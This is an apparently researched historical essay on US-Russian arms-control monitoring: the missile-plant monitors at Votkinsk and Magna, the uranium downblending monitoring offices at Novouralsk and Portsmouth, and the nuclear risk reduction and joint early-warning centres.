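Commanders served short tours. For the first 16 months, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell replaced each other every three to four weeks. Later commanders usually stayed for a month or two and then came back. Lieutenant Colonel Mark Dues had led the team four times by February 1991. The Soviet team in Utah rotated its leaders in much the same way, and nine officers shared 18 turns between July 1988 and May 1991. Repeated tours gave the officers regular breaks without bringing in someone new each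 time. Contractors could stay much longer, and Sanders was still at Votkinsk 21 months after she arrived.

Language skills on both sides made communication easier. Englund and Connell were fluent in Russian and had been military attachés in Moscow, and sergeants served as translators on the agency's inspection teams (Harahan, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the Soviet Defence Ministry hired a group of young women who had just graduated in languages, and that some of the contacts at the plant led to marriages. At the time, Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviet side had to prove that a shipment was innocent. Years later, he spoke warmly of the rocket forces officers he had worked with.

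The treaty made each sending party pay for its inspectors' housing, and the two agencies agreed that the host would build it. At Votkinsk, Soviet workers put up three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna. The Americans flew in the furniture and equipment on ten military cargo flights in January 1989, when it was about −39°C. In West Jordan, Utah, the Soviet team chose a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the two teams moved in about two weeks apart in April 1989.

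The whole programme cost much more than these sums. Initial estimates for the agency's INF work were up to 400 staff and over $120 million a year, which covered Votkinsk, the escorts at Magna and all the short visits to other sites. According to a tally at FAS, the agency made 452 of those visits and escorted 270 foreign teams between July 1988 and an unstated later year. The treaty had opened 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, so the imbalance is weak evidence of how keen each side was.

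### What the Soviet team did in Utah

The Soviet Union used its right to monitor from the start. Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived on 2 July 1988 with 21 inspectors and delayed monitoring until 5 July out of respect for the American holiday. His team then worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and checked the 400 to 500 vehicles that entered and left the plant each week. The list of Soviet team leaders has no gaps until it ends in May 1991.

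The Soviet inspectors spent much less on equipment. In 1989 they had four television cameras to the Americans' 28, and they measured vehicles with a striped pole. The treaty allowed them an X-ray machine, but they decided not to install one, and they hardly needed it because there was no lookalike missile at Magna.

The Soviet presence in Utah was probably more useful as leverage than as verification. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the team in Utah, and Englund and Connell flew to Magna to see for themselves, according to FAS. American officials came to follow a rule of equal treatment when answering Soviet requests at either site. The comfort and freedom of the Americans at Votkinsk therefore depended partly on how their colleagues behaved at Magna, 15 miles from Salt Lake City.

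The Soviet team in Utah also had a public role that nobody had planned. Clubs, schools and families sent the inspectors so many invitations that the team chief had to choose among them. The inspectors gave talks and went to sports events, always with escorts, but could not visit private homes.

### Counting missiles under START I

INF monitoring ended in 2001, but American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, which had entered into force in 1994. START I monitors counted missiles that Russia was allowed to make, whereas INF inspectors had checked whether a missile was of a banned type.

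The count mattered because the SS-25 travelled on a road vehicle and was hard to find once it left the factory. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the United States first wanted to ban such mobile missiles but settled for limits when the Soviet Union refused. Each side could have up to 1,100 warheads on mobile long-range missiles and keep up to 250 of the missiles in storage. Monitors at the assembly plant counted new missiles as they entered the force. The two governments also recorded each missile's serial number, which inspectors could check during base visits. If inspectors had found an unrecorded number, they would have had reason to ask where the missile came from.

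START I provided for monitoring at Votkinsk, at Pavlohrad in Ukraine, which had assembled the rail-mobile SS-24, and at Promontory, Utah, which had made a stage of the American Peacekeeper. Peacekeeper production ended, so Russia had no American plant to monitor.

The inspectors at Votkinsk also saw fewer and fewer missiles. The Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s, but by the end of START I Russia was adding fewer than ten. One American inspector called the work "very monotonous" and said that months could pass without a missile to inspect. The treaty expired in December 2009 and the Americans left, after more than 21 years at the plant.

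### Why New START had no one at the gate

New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, does not permit continuous monitoring at missile plants. Russia had pressed for easier rules on mobile missiles because the old ones in practice restricted only Russia. The presidents had also agreed in July 2009 to make verification simpler and cheaper.

The American government had its own reasons to accept. After 15 years of START I, it was confident that it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had. Russia was building so few that it would struggle to fill its permitted total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, let alone hide a reserve. American planners no longer took seriously the old fear that mobile launchers would reload during a nuclear war. Some on both sides thought mobile missiles made war less likely, because a country whose missiles could survive an attack would not have to fire first.

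New START replaced the monitors with several weaker checks that supported each other. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk and report its arrival elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that this helped the United States track the missile by satellite. Every missile had a serial number in a shared database, and a missile spotted away from its listed location was a violation. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads, and eight were for stored or converted weapons.

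The main argument against the change is that the host writes the notifications. A monitor at the gate counts missiles whether or not the host reports them, while a satellite detects them only if it is observing the plant at the right moment. New START also dropped the limit on stored missiles, just as the United States gave up its independent count of new ones. Critics such as Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, asked whether Russia could put stored missiles on railway launchers that the treaty's definition of a mobile launcher seemed to leave out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's defenders answered that a broader definition covered any device that could launch such a missile, and that the cap of 800 launchers and bombers limited how many extra missiles Russia could use quickly.

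Dropping the monitors was reasonable given the evidence available in 2010. Keeping a team in the Urals to see fewer than ten missiles a year was poor value when inspectors could look for the same missiles at their bases. But the confidence that justified the decision came largely from the monitors' work and would fade as new missiles replaced the ones they had counted. The decision also assumed that the other checks would continue.

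### On-site verification since New START

On 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits but would allow no inspections, send no data and attend no meetings of the treaty's commission. The United States stopped sending its own twice-yearly data, the Congressional Research Service reports. Both governments kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

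Russia ended every form of access and discussion that New START provided. It would probably have ended a resident team's access to Votkinsk too, since it had no obvious reason to make an exception for the most intrusive form of access. Still, a team in place until then would have given the United States 13 more years of independent counting.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement since then has given either country the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. The Votkinsk team has no successor. In *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026), Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Fox News that "all countries are really left with national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence. He expected each side to plan for a more uncertain future without the treaty's limits.

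The American government did not want to preserve the old system. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026, citing China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that his spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to observe the old terms in the meantime. China declined to join disarmament talks at that stage.

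Six months later there was still no dialogue on a replacement, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). According to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if that account is accurate, such a statement does not give inspectors the right to look inside railcars.

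## The uranium monitoring offices at Novouralsk and Portsmouth, 1996 to 2013

While American inspectors were still counting missiles at Votkinsk, a smaller group of Americans lived in Novouralsk, another closed city in the Urals. They checked that Russia was diluting uranium from its nuclear warheads into fuel for power stations. The Americans ran their office for 16 years, though often with very few people. Russia could keep a matching office at the Portsmouth uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio, but there is little evidence that any Russians ever lived in Ohio to run it.

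### A purchase with monitoring attached

In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons over 20 years, and the United States agreed to buy the product for about $12 billion. Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, while reactor fuel is 4 or 5 per cent. In *Energy from Bombs*, Timbie (2004) gives the reasoning from inside the State Department, which was that diluted uranium could not be stolen for use in a bomb and would need less elaborate protection. USEC, which the American government owned until 1998, bought the fuel from Tenex, a company under Russia's atomic energy ministry.

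The American government worried that Russia would sell it newly made fuel and keep the weapons uranium. Russia had the plants to do this. It diluted the weapons uranium with "blendstock", uranium containing 1.5 per cent uranium-235. By Timbie's figures, producing a year's blendstock took about 4 million units of enrichment work, and making the same fuel from natural uranium would have taken about 5.5 million, less than 40 per cent more. Russia could then have kept 30 tons of weapons uranium a year, enough for about 1,200 warheads.

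The Russian government had the opposite worry, that American plants would enrich the fuel back up to weapons grade. *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures*, a U.S. Department of Energy brochure from about 1999, describes the monitoring rights each government gave the other. Americans could monitor four Russian plants, and Russians could monitor Portsmouth and the five American factories that made the reactor fuel. Each side also had a "permanent presence office" at one of the other's plants. According to *HEU Transparency Program*, an Argonne National Laboratory paper, the negotiators wanted to avoid the "rigid verification procedures" of earlier treaties. They settled for transparency measures, and 16 technical annexes set out what monitors could do at each plant.

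The most independent account of the early years is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. Most of the later figures come from the agencies and laboratories that ran the monitoring. GAO explains why visits alone were not enough. The Americans could make six visits a year to each plant, but each lasted at most five days and required 30 working days' notice. The Russians would have had about six weeks to prepare for each visit, and no monitors in the plant for eleven months of the year. In August 1996 the Energy Department opened the office at Novouralsk so that monitors could enter the plant every day.

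### What the monitors could and could not check

The work began at two other plants, in Seversk and Ozersk, where weapons parts arrived in sealed containers. *U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes how monitors followed a part without seeing it. They recorded the container's serial number and used a gamma-ray detector to confirm that it held highly enriched uranium and that a workshop container was empty. Technicians then moved the part into the workshop container, and a second pair of measurements should have given the reverse result. This procedure hid the part's shape, which both countries kept secret.

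Russian workers cut the part into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, purified it and turned it into uranium hexafluoride gas. Monitors watched most of these steps and put American seals on randomly chosen containers before they moved between sites. At Novouralsk, the resident monitors could watch the gas mix with the blendstock. They could also seal containers and some equipment, and copy the plant's records of how much uranium went in and came out. Analysts in the United States compared the copies with what the monitors had seen.

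The monitors were not certified to work in Russian plants, so when GAO wrote its review, Russian technicians operated the American detectors and recorded the results while the monitors watched. This weakened the checks less than it might seem, because the Americans calibrated the detectors in the United States and a technician would have found it hard to fake a reading in front of a specialist who knew what it should be. Sampling depended more on the Russians, whose technicians both took and analysed the samples. Monitors could ask for samples from the pipes at Novouralsk up to four times a year. By October 1998 the technicians had analysed 11, for which the Energy Department paid $124,391. All 11 showed that the plant was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but each showed this only for the moment it was taken.

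The biggest gap in the monitoring came before the uranium reached any of the four plants, because Americans had no access to the places where Russia dismantled warheads. They could not tell whether a part came from a newly dismantled warhead or from a store of spare parts. GAO cites an estimate that Russia held 1,270 tons of highly enriched uranium at the end of 1994, not all of it in weapons. The monitoring was therefore better evidence that Russia was getting rid of weapons uranium than that it was getting rid of warheads. When the American energy secretary asked for more access to dismantlement in 1998, the Russian ministry answered that such access belonged in a separate arms control agreement.

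The monitors also started late. USEC received 1,487 tons of fuel between 1995 and 1998, and 496 tons of it, about a third, left Russia before the measures applied at the plant that made it, including everything delivered in 1995. American officials told GAO that they chose this to get the material out of Russia quickly and let Russia start earning money while negotiators worked out the rules. Their choice made sense if the fuel came from weapons uranium, but they could not yet check that. Some early shipments contained traces of plutonium. This is consistent with Soviet weapons uranium, much of which reportedly came from used reactor fuel, but it doesn't prove the origin of any particular shipment.

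### An advance of $100 million for better access

In October 1996 the Russian ministry agreed to stronger measures, and in December USEC paid $100 million in advance for future fuel deliveries. This sum was not added to the price. In return for the early payment, Russia agreed to let monitors bring portable detectors, enter the rooms where weapons parts arrived, and watch the parts being cut. It also agreed to instruments that would measure the blending continuously.

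By February 1998 the Energy Department was reporting that Russia had carried out 95 per cent of the measures tied to the payment, but that figure was a poor measure of what the Americans had gained. More than a year later they were still negotiating to see the cutting, and had offered to let the Russians shroud the parts. The continuous monitoring instruments had reached only one of the three blending plants, two years late, and were not yet in routine use. A Russian official told GAO in September 1998 that the installation at Novouralsk was a pilot test, with no specific plans for the other two plants. American officials replied that the 1996 deal had already given them the right to install the instruments. Because USEC had paid the whole sum at the start, the Americans had no later instalment to withhold. They could have stopped buying the fuel, but they wanted the purchases to continue.

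The Americans refused one cylinder of fuel. Monitors found in 1997 that it did not meet the agreement's requirements, and in October the State Department told the Russian ministry that it would not accept the cylinder. USEC paid for it under a separate commercial contract in February 1999, which ended the dispute, though neither government had publicly explained where the uranium came from.

Money also caused the worst interruption. American trade restrictions largely kept Russia from being paid for the natural uranium component of the fuel, about a third of its value, and in August 1998 Tenex suspended deliveries. They resumed after the two governments reached a settlement in March 1999 that included a $325 million American purchase. The monitors could do nothing about the pricing dispute, but they kept their access and made all six of their permitted visits in 1998 to both Seversk and Zelenogorsk,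 the third blending site. Because the settlement led to some natural uranium going back to Russia, Americans gained the right to count the cylinders once a year. On four visits between 2001 and 2004, the count matched Russia's declaration.

### How many Americans were at Novouralsk

GAO reports that two to four monitors usually staffed the office, that the Energy Department replaced them every two months, and that 55 people served there between August 1996 and March 1999. If each served one full two-month term, an average of 3.4 people were there at a time over those 32 months. This fits GAO's range and the three or four monitors that Benton, Thomas and colleagues reported in 1999. They described the office as staffed all year except over Christmas and, more recently, for an occasional week at other times.

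By 2005 the office was smaller. Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, expected ten monitors to serve that year, most of them for two months. Five successive pairs serving two months each would have covered 83 per cent of the year. Argonne National Laboratory's *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program*, a flyer from after August 2002, describes the office as "staffed almost eighty percent of the time". Benton, Leich and DiSabatino (2006), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program*, give 80 per cent for the 2005 fiscal year, against a goal of 76 per cent. That goal means the managers had planned to leave the office empty for almost a quarter of the time.

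Attendance was much lower when measured in person-months. According to the Energy Department's brochure, up to four monitors could be present all year round, which comes to 48 person-months a year. Ten people serving two months each would have used 20 of those, or 42 per cent.

The programme's totals provide a check on these figures. By October 2005 American monitors had spent nearly 11,000 monitor-days at the four Russian plants, where one monitor-day is one person present for one day. About 6,300 of these belonged to the short visits, which leaves about 4,700 for the office. From August 1996 to the end of 2005 there were about 3,400 days, so the average was:

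(11,000 − 6,300) ÷ 3,400 ≈ 1.4 people a day

This calculation assumes that both totals end at about the same date, although the visit total included trips planned up to December. It also treats "nearly 11,000" as 11,000 and counts every day, including weekends and the weeks when the office was closed.

An average of 1.4 monitors is hard to reconcile with the 55 early monitors. If each of the 55 spent two months at Novouralsk and every day counted, they would have used about 3,350 of the 4,700 monitor-days by March 1999. The remaining 1,350, spread over almost seven years, would average about 0.5 monitors a day, but an office staffed 80 per cent of the time must average at least 0.8.

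The most likely explanation is that the programme counted only working days at the plant. The figures for the visits support this, since the 184 visits averaged 34 monitor-days each, or about seven people for five days, and Benton and colleagues put the usual team at five to ten people for five days. If the office used the same method, it averaged nearly two people per working day. The early monitors would then have accounted for about 2,400 monitor-days, leaving an average of 1.3 people per working day for the later years. That is a little below the 1.7 that ten two-month terms imply for 2005, but rounding and some shorter stays could explain the difference. The office probably began with three or four people and shrank to one or two.

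Argonne recruited the monitors, scheduled their terms and helped them get Russian clearances and visas. In its flyer, it described keeping the office staffed as a challenge, even though only two people were needed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes a smaller obstacle. Monitors could not enter a nuclear plant without a dosimeter, a badge that records radiation exposure, and airport security staff sometimes took the badges away, so the laboratory kept spares at two places in Russia.

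### Was the Russian office ever occupied?

The Energy Department's brochure lists the Russian office at Portsmouth as established, and lists American help in setting it up as one of the programme's achievements, but gives no opening date or staff numbers. GAO's review describes the American office at length but mentions only visits by the Russians. The 2005 paper also describes only visits. Russia may have had a room and the right to use it without ever posting anyone there.

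According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Portsmouth stopped processing the Russian uranium in May 2001. The work moved to a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Even if some Russians did live in Ohio, they cannot have had much to monitor after that. The Portsmouth office therefore had a purpose for about five years at most, compared with 16 for the American office at Novouralsk.

GAO counted seven Russian visits to American facilities between 1996 and 1998, but Benton and colleagues called the visit of October 2005 the fifth. The counts may differ because one trip could include several facilities. On the two-week trip in October 2005, seven Russian monitors went to three facilities, Paducah and two fuel factories. If GAO counted each facility separately, its seven visits could have been only three or four trips. GAO may also have included introductory visits, as it did when it counted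 the American ones, or the later paper may have started its count after 1998. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

The Russian presence was small under any of these explanations. Five trips like the one in 2005 would come to about 350 monitor-days, roughly 3 per cent of the American total. Even if the two counts did not overlap, Russia would have made 12 visits in ten years, while the Americans made 184 and also kept an office.

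Russia had less to worry about. The United States no longer needed new highly enriched uranium for weapons, and Portsmouth officials told GAO that federal licensing rules prohibited them from making it from the Russian fuel. Russia does not seem to have been very suspicious, since it relied on these assurances and kept selling the fuel year after year with hardly anyone at Portsmouth to monitor it. It also had a right to see the documents that tracked the fuel.

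Low concern is probably not the whole explanation, since the Soviet inspectors in Utah also had little to find, yet they stayed there around the clock. The Russian government was short of money in the 1990s and may have seen no point in paying for an office that would discover nothing. It did not abandon its rights, however, and seems to have kept them in reserve. Thomas's *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* describes closing rules that the two governments signed in February 2013. Russia could make a final visit to each American facility and then had 75 days after receiving the last documents to ask questions. Thomas expected some of the fuel to remain in those facilities into 2015.

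The weak Russian presence does not seem to have harmed the American one. Unlike the team at Votkinsk, the Americans at Novouralsk had few Russian counterparts in the United States whose treatment could serve as leverage. Their leverage came instead from the uranium purchase, because Russia was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from a customer that insisted on monitoring.

### How the instruments followed the uranium

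Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two American government laboratories, developed the continuous instruments, which they called the Blend Down Monitoring System. At each blending plant, the weapons uranium and the blendstock flowed through separate pipes into a third pipe that carried the fuel. The instruments sat on the outside of all three pipes, so they did not interrupt production. Russia supplied the radioactive sources for them.

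By measuring enrichment, the instruments determined what share of the uranium in each pipe was uranium-235. This isotope emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and a detector counted them. A high count could mean highly enriched gas or simply a lot of gas, so the system also had to measure density. It sent gamma rays from another source through the pipe and recorded how many came out on the other side, since denser gas absorbs more of them. For a given pipe:

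enrichment ∝ count of 186-keV gamma rays ÷ density of the gas

The system measured flow by marking the gas and timing its movement along the pipe. A shutter opened and closed every ten seconds in front of a californium source, which emits neutrons. When the shutter was open, the neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments travelled with the gas and gave off gamma rays, which detectors farther down the pipe picked up as pulses. The distance divided by the delay gave the speed of the gas. This speed, the density and enrichment of the gas, and the width of the pipe together gave the amount of uranium-235 passing each second.

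The designers added a slower signal to show where the weapons uranium went. They kept the shutter on the weapons uranium pipe closed during alternate ten-minute periods. If the gas flowed into the fuel, the detectors on the fuel pipe should show the same pattern. Russia could not pass this test by running uranium past the detectors on the weapons uranium pipe and then sending it back to storage while it filled the fuel cylinders from another source.

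The readings also had to be consistent with each other. In a normal year Russia mixed 30 tons of weapons uranium with 885 tons of blendstock, according to Timbie. The weapons uranium, at 90 per cent enrichment, contained about 27 tons of uranium-235, and the blendstock, at 1.5 per cent, contained about 13 tons. The 915 tons of fuel should therefore have been about 4.4 per cent enriched, and any other result would have meant one of the declared figures was wrong.

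GAO gives the design accuracy of the flow measurement as plus or minus 20 per cent. On 30 tons, that is 6 tons, or enough uranium for about 240 warheads. Analysts could reduce the uncertainty by comparing the readings with the plant's accounts and with the weight of the fuel that the United States received. But State Department and Livermore officials acknowledged that the system could not show whether the uranium came from a weapon. It recorded enrichment and movement, and weapons-grade uranium from a storeroom would have produced the same readings.

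American technicians installed the instruments at Novouralsk in early 1999, after delays caused by Russian licensing and Russian concern about how the Americans would use the data. Zelenogorsk received its set in 2003 and Seversk in October 2004, after which the system covered all the blending. By then Russia had diluted about 225 tons, or 45 per cent of the total. This estimate subtracts 15 months of blending at the normal rate from the 261.7 tons that Benton and colleagues reported for the end of 2005.

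### Did the instruments replace people?

NNSA's *2012 Fall NIS Highlights* (2012), a newsletter from the part of the Energy Department that ran the programme, explains that monitors first staffed the Novouralsk office full time to check that blending continued without a break. After instruments for the pipes arrived in 1999, the agency gradually reduced the staff to save money and disturb the plant less. The attendance figures fit this account, falling from three or four people before the change to about two in 2005.

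Before 1999, an empty office left a gap in monitoring. The plant could process several tons of material while the monitors were home for Christmas, and they could not tell from a few samples a year what had gone through the pipes. Once the instruments worked, they kept recording during these absences. Benton and colleagues report that the equipment was operable 100 per cent of the time in the 2005 fiscal year, when the office was staffed 80 per cent of the time. Lower staffing became acceptable because the monitors' main job no longer required them to be there.

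The other two blending plants never had a resident office. After 2004 they had the same instruments as Novouralsk and up to six visits a year, and the Energy Department was willing to rely on these, so the two residents at Novouralsk probably added little by then. They could still notice unusual activity and ask the plant's staff about it, but the available accounts do not describe a case in which this revealed something the instruments had missed.

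The instruments did much less to replace the visiting teams. They measured gas in pipes, but people still had to check the containers, seals and records for the weapons parts, shavings and oxide. Monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In the 2005 fiscal year they made 22 of the 24 permitted visits, while the office had about half the staff it could have had.

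The agency closed the office on 28 September 2012, when Russia had diluted 463 of the 500 tons, and replaced it with six four-day visits a year. Russia diluted the remaining 37 tons in 2013. The office was no longer essential by the end, but waiting for the instruments in 1996 would have been a mistake. Russia did not agree to them until two months after monitors moved to Novouralsk, and another eight years passed before they covered all three plants.

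## Joint and paired nuclear warning centres

An officer whose screen shows an incoming missile has minutes to assess it, far less than the months that the monitors at Novouralsk had to compare their readings with the plant's records. The United States and Russia tried three designs to keep such an officer from making a mistake: linked national centres, a temporary joint centre in Colorado at the turn of 2000, and a permanent joint centre in Moscow that never opened.

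Two incidents show what the officer might get wrong. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early warning system falsely reported five missiles coming from the United States, and Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided not to escalate the alert. In 1995 the Russian system detected a real rocket, which Norwegian scientists had launched for weather research. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate his "nuclear briefcase". The Norwegians had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch, but the message never reached the Defence Ministry.

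Advance notice of launches can prevent a mistake like the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, provided it reaches the right people. It could not have helped Stanislav Petrov in 1983, because the missiles reported by his warning system did not exist. He needed to know whether anyone else's sensors had also detected them.

### How the mixed crews disappeared

In 1982 a working group under U.S. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The two sides would use them to exchange information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, to stay in contact if terrorists threatened to use a nuclear weapon, and to discuss nuclear doctrine. According to a U.S. Congress document, the group wanted each country to post liaison officers to the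 other's centre first, with jointly manned centres to come later.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. By then they had dropped the mixed crews. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) reports that the Pentagon feared Soviet officers would use the Washington centre for espionage, and that Kremlin officials feared losing secrets through the one in Moscow. The Pentagon did not want the American centre in its building, so the State Department housed it.

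The two sides kept one part of the joint plan, under which each would let designated officers from the other's embassy into its centre. Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not mention these officers in their history of the centres, so this right of access probably mattered little in practice.

Most of the topics planned for the centres were also dropped. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov dispute this, citing CIA reports from the time. According to those reports, the American delegation proposed several wider roles, including notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The reports are good evidence about why the topics were narrowed, but they do not explain why the centres were not jointly staffed. Both governments had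 their own reasons to refuse joint staffing.

### Messages, tests and the watch desk

The 1987 agreement has no end date, and each government decides how to staff its own centre, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The American centre opened at the State Department on 22 March 1988, and its counterpart is in the Defence Ministry in Moscow. Foreign Service officers, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre 24 hours a day. When a message arrives, they translate it and pass it to the agencies that need it.

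The centres began work on the INF Treaty almost at once, and nearly all of the 1,800 treaty messages they had exchanged by the end of 1988 were about it. The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna did the monitoring. The centres' staff could only pass on what the two governments chose to report, although a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, had told Warner that the centres would be "monitoring the heartbeat of this treaty".

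Most messages follow a format the governments agreed in advance, so staff do not need a senior official to approve each one. The work is routine. By its own count, the American centre sent and received 12,892 notifications under New START from 2017 to 2022, but only 76 service and miscellaneous messages. The staff in Washington and Moscow contact each other every two hours to test the line, about 4,400 times a year. These tests also check attendance, since each side should know within two hours if the other's desk is empty.

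The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, American forces went on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the United States had moved to DEFCON 3 and that this was "not directed at Russia". DEFCON 3 is the middle of a five-step scale, although the State Department calls it the forces' highest alert level. This was an easy case, because the reason for the alert was on television and President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help.

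Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that Norway's 1995 notice would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian centre. This is plausible, since the centre is inside the ministry that the notice never reached, but someone there would still have had to get it to the early warning crew in time. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, is sympathetic to the centres, but she and Zhukov accept that the centres' effect on risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

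### Nineteen Russian officers in Colorado

Many older computers stored the year as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, told The Washington Times (1999) that this made a launch on a false signal more likely. The Pentagon said there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation, but it still put considerable effort into setting up a joint centre.

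The two defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed the agreement on 13 September 1999, and US and Russian officers began the joint watch on 30 December. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* describes a room on the second floor of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base, with clusters of desks, computers, a large display and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia.

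Nineteen Russian officers served there over the New Year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. Nineteen officers were enough for six crews, and three crews working eight-hour shifts would cover a day, so the Russian seats were easy to keep filled for such a short posting.

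The crews received their data from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. It came mainly from long-range radars and from satellites that detect the heat of a launch. SpaceDaily reports that Cohen also promised the Russians live information about other worrying events that a computer fault might cause, such as airspace violations.

If a faulty computer in Russia had shown five missiles, as in 1983, the duty officer there could have called Colorado on the red telephone and asked a Russian colleague to check whether the American data showed a launch. If the American sensors detected a launch, the officers in the room would discuss it and report their findings to Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel David Hale of the U.S. Air Force told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the crews were "a fusion center between Moscow and Cheyenne Mountain", the site of NORAD's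 underground command post.

The joint watch could have helped Petrov recognise a false alarm, which the paired centres could not. A denial from Washington would have come from the suspected attacker, whereas the man on the telephone in Colorado was a Russian officer who could see the screen himself. The arrangement was much less useful against deceit, because the Americans controlled the data entering the room and could have hidden an attack of their own from the display. Russian officers could have compared the display with launches they knew about from other sources, but a feed that was accurate every day until the attack would have passed that check.

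The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* (2004) reports that Russian officers used the American centre "for months at the end of 1999". This is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. The Arms Control Association wrote shortly beforehand that the Russians would arrive on 21 December, leaving only ten days before the New Year. The centre was always meant to be temporary, and the Russians probably used it for weeks rather than months.

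The officers shared a watch while their governments were quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya. This is evidence that a joint office can work during a short period of bad relations. It is much weaker evidence of how well the crews would have handled a false attack warning, because they are not known to have faced one. Lieutenant Colonel Jon Wicklund, who had written the centre's operating procedures, was already looking ahead to a permanent centre and said that talks could begin in February or March.

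### The Moscow centre that never opened

In September 1998 President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin announced plans to share early warning data. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. According to the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), the centre's aims included minimising the consequences of a false warning of missile attack.

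The centre would have gone further than the one in Colorado because both countries were to supply data. American and Russian staff would have monitored launches together in "near-real time", as Bleek describes it. Blair, an early supporter of the idea, told the Monitor that the two countries' systems would perform 20 to 70 per cent better together than each did alone. Russia had seven radars between the Baltic and Azerbaijan, some of which could detect launches in the Middle East, and the United States had better satellites.

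The staff might not have seen data that good. Cole (2000) reported in a short news item, *Strategic Weapons*, that neither country would identify the source of its data and that some of the data might be degraded for security. Hiding the source would have been a serious limitation, because an officer who cannot tell whether a missile track came from a radar or a satellite will find it harder to judge whether one faulty sensor produced it.

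The memorandum took effect on the day it was signed. It was to last ten years, with five-year extensions if both sides agreed, and either side could end it on six months' notice (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, *Memorandum of Agreement*, 2000). The centre was therefore fully established in law before it had a usable building, and it never progressed beyond that stage.

The reasons were taxes and liability. The Pentagon planned to convert a building on the outskirts of Moscow and bring in American equipment. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment and accept liability for any injury or property damage caused by the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these matters within two months. Fox News (2015) reports his remarks, though the text seems to date from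 about 2001.

The liability provisions were still unsettled in June 2008, when American lawyers discussed them with the Russian Foreign Ministry in Moscow. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes liability and taxation as an obstacle since 2000. The Russian side agreed at the meeting to use a joint statement on liability, but this attempt to revive the centre also failed to open it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, a summary of a study by academics, scientists and officials, calls the centre "currently non-operational", though nobody had ever staffed it.

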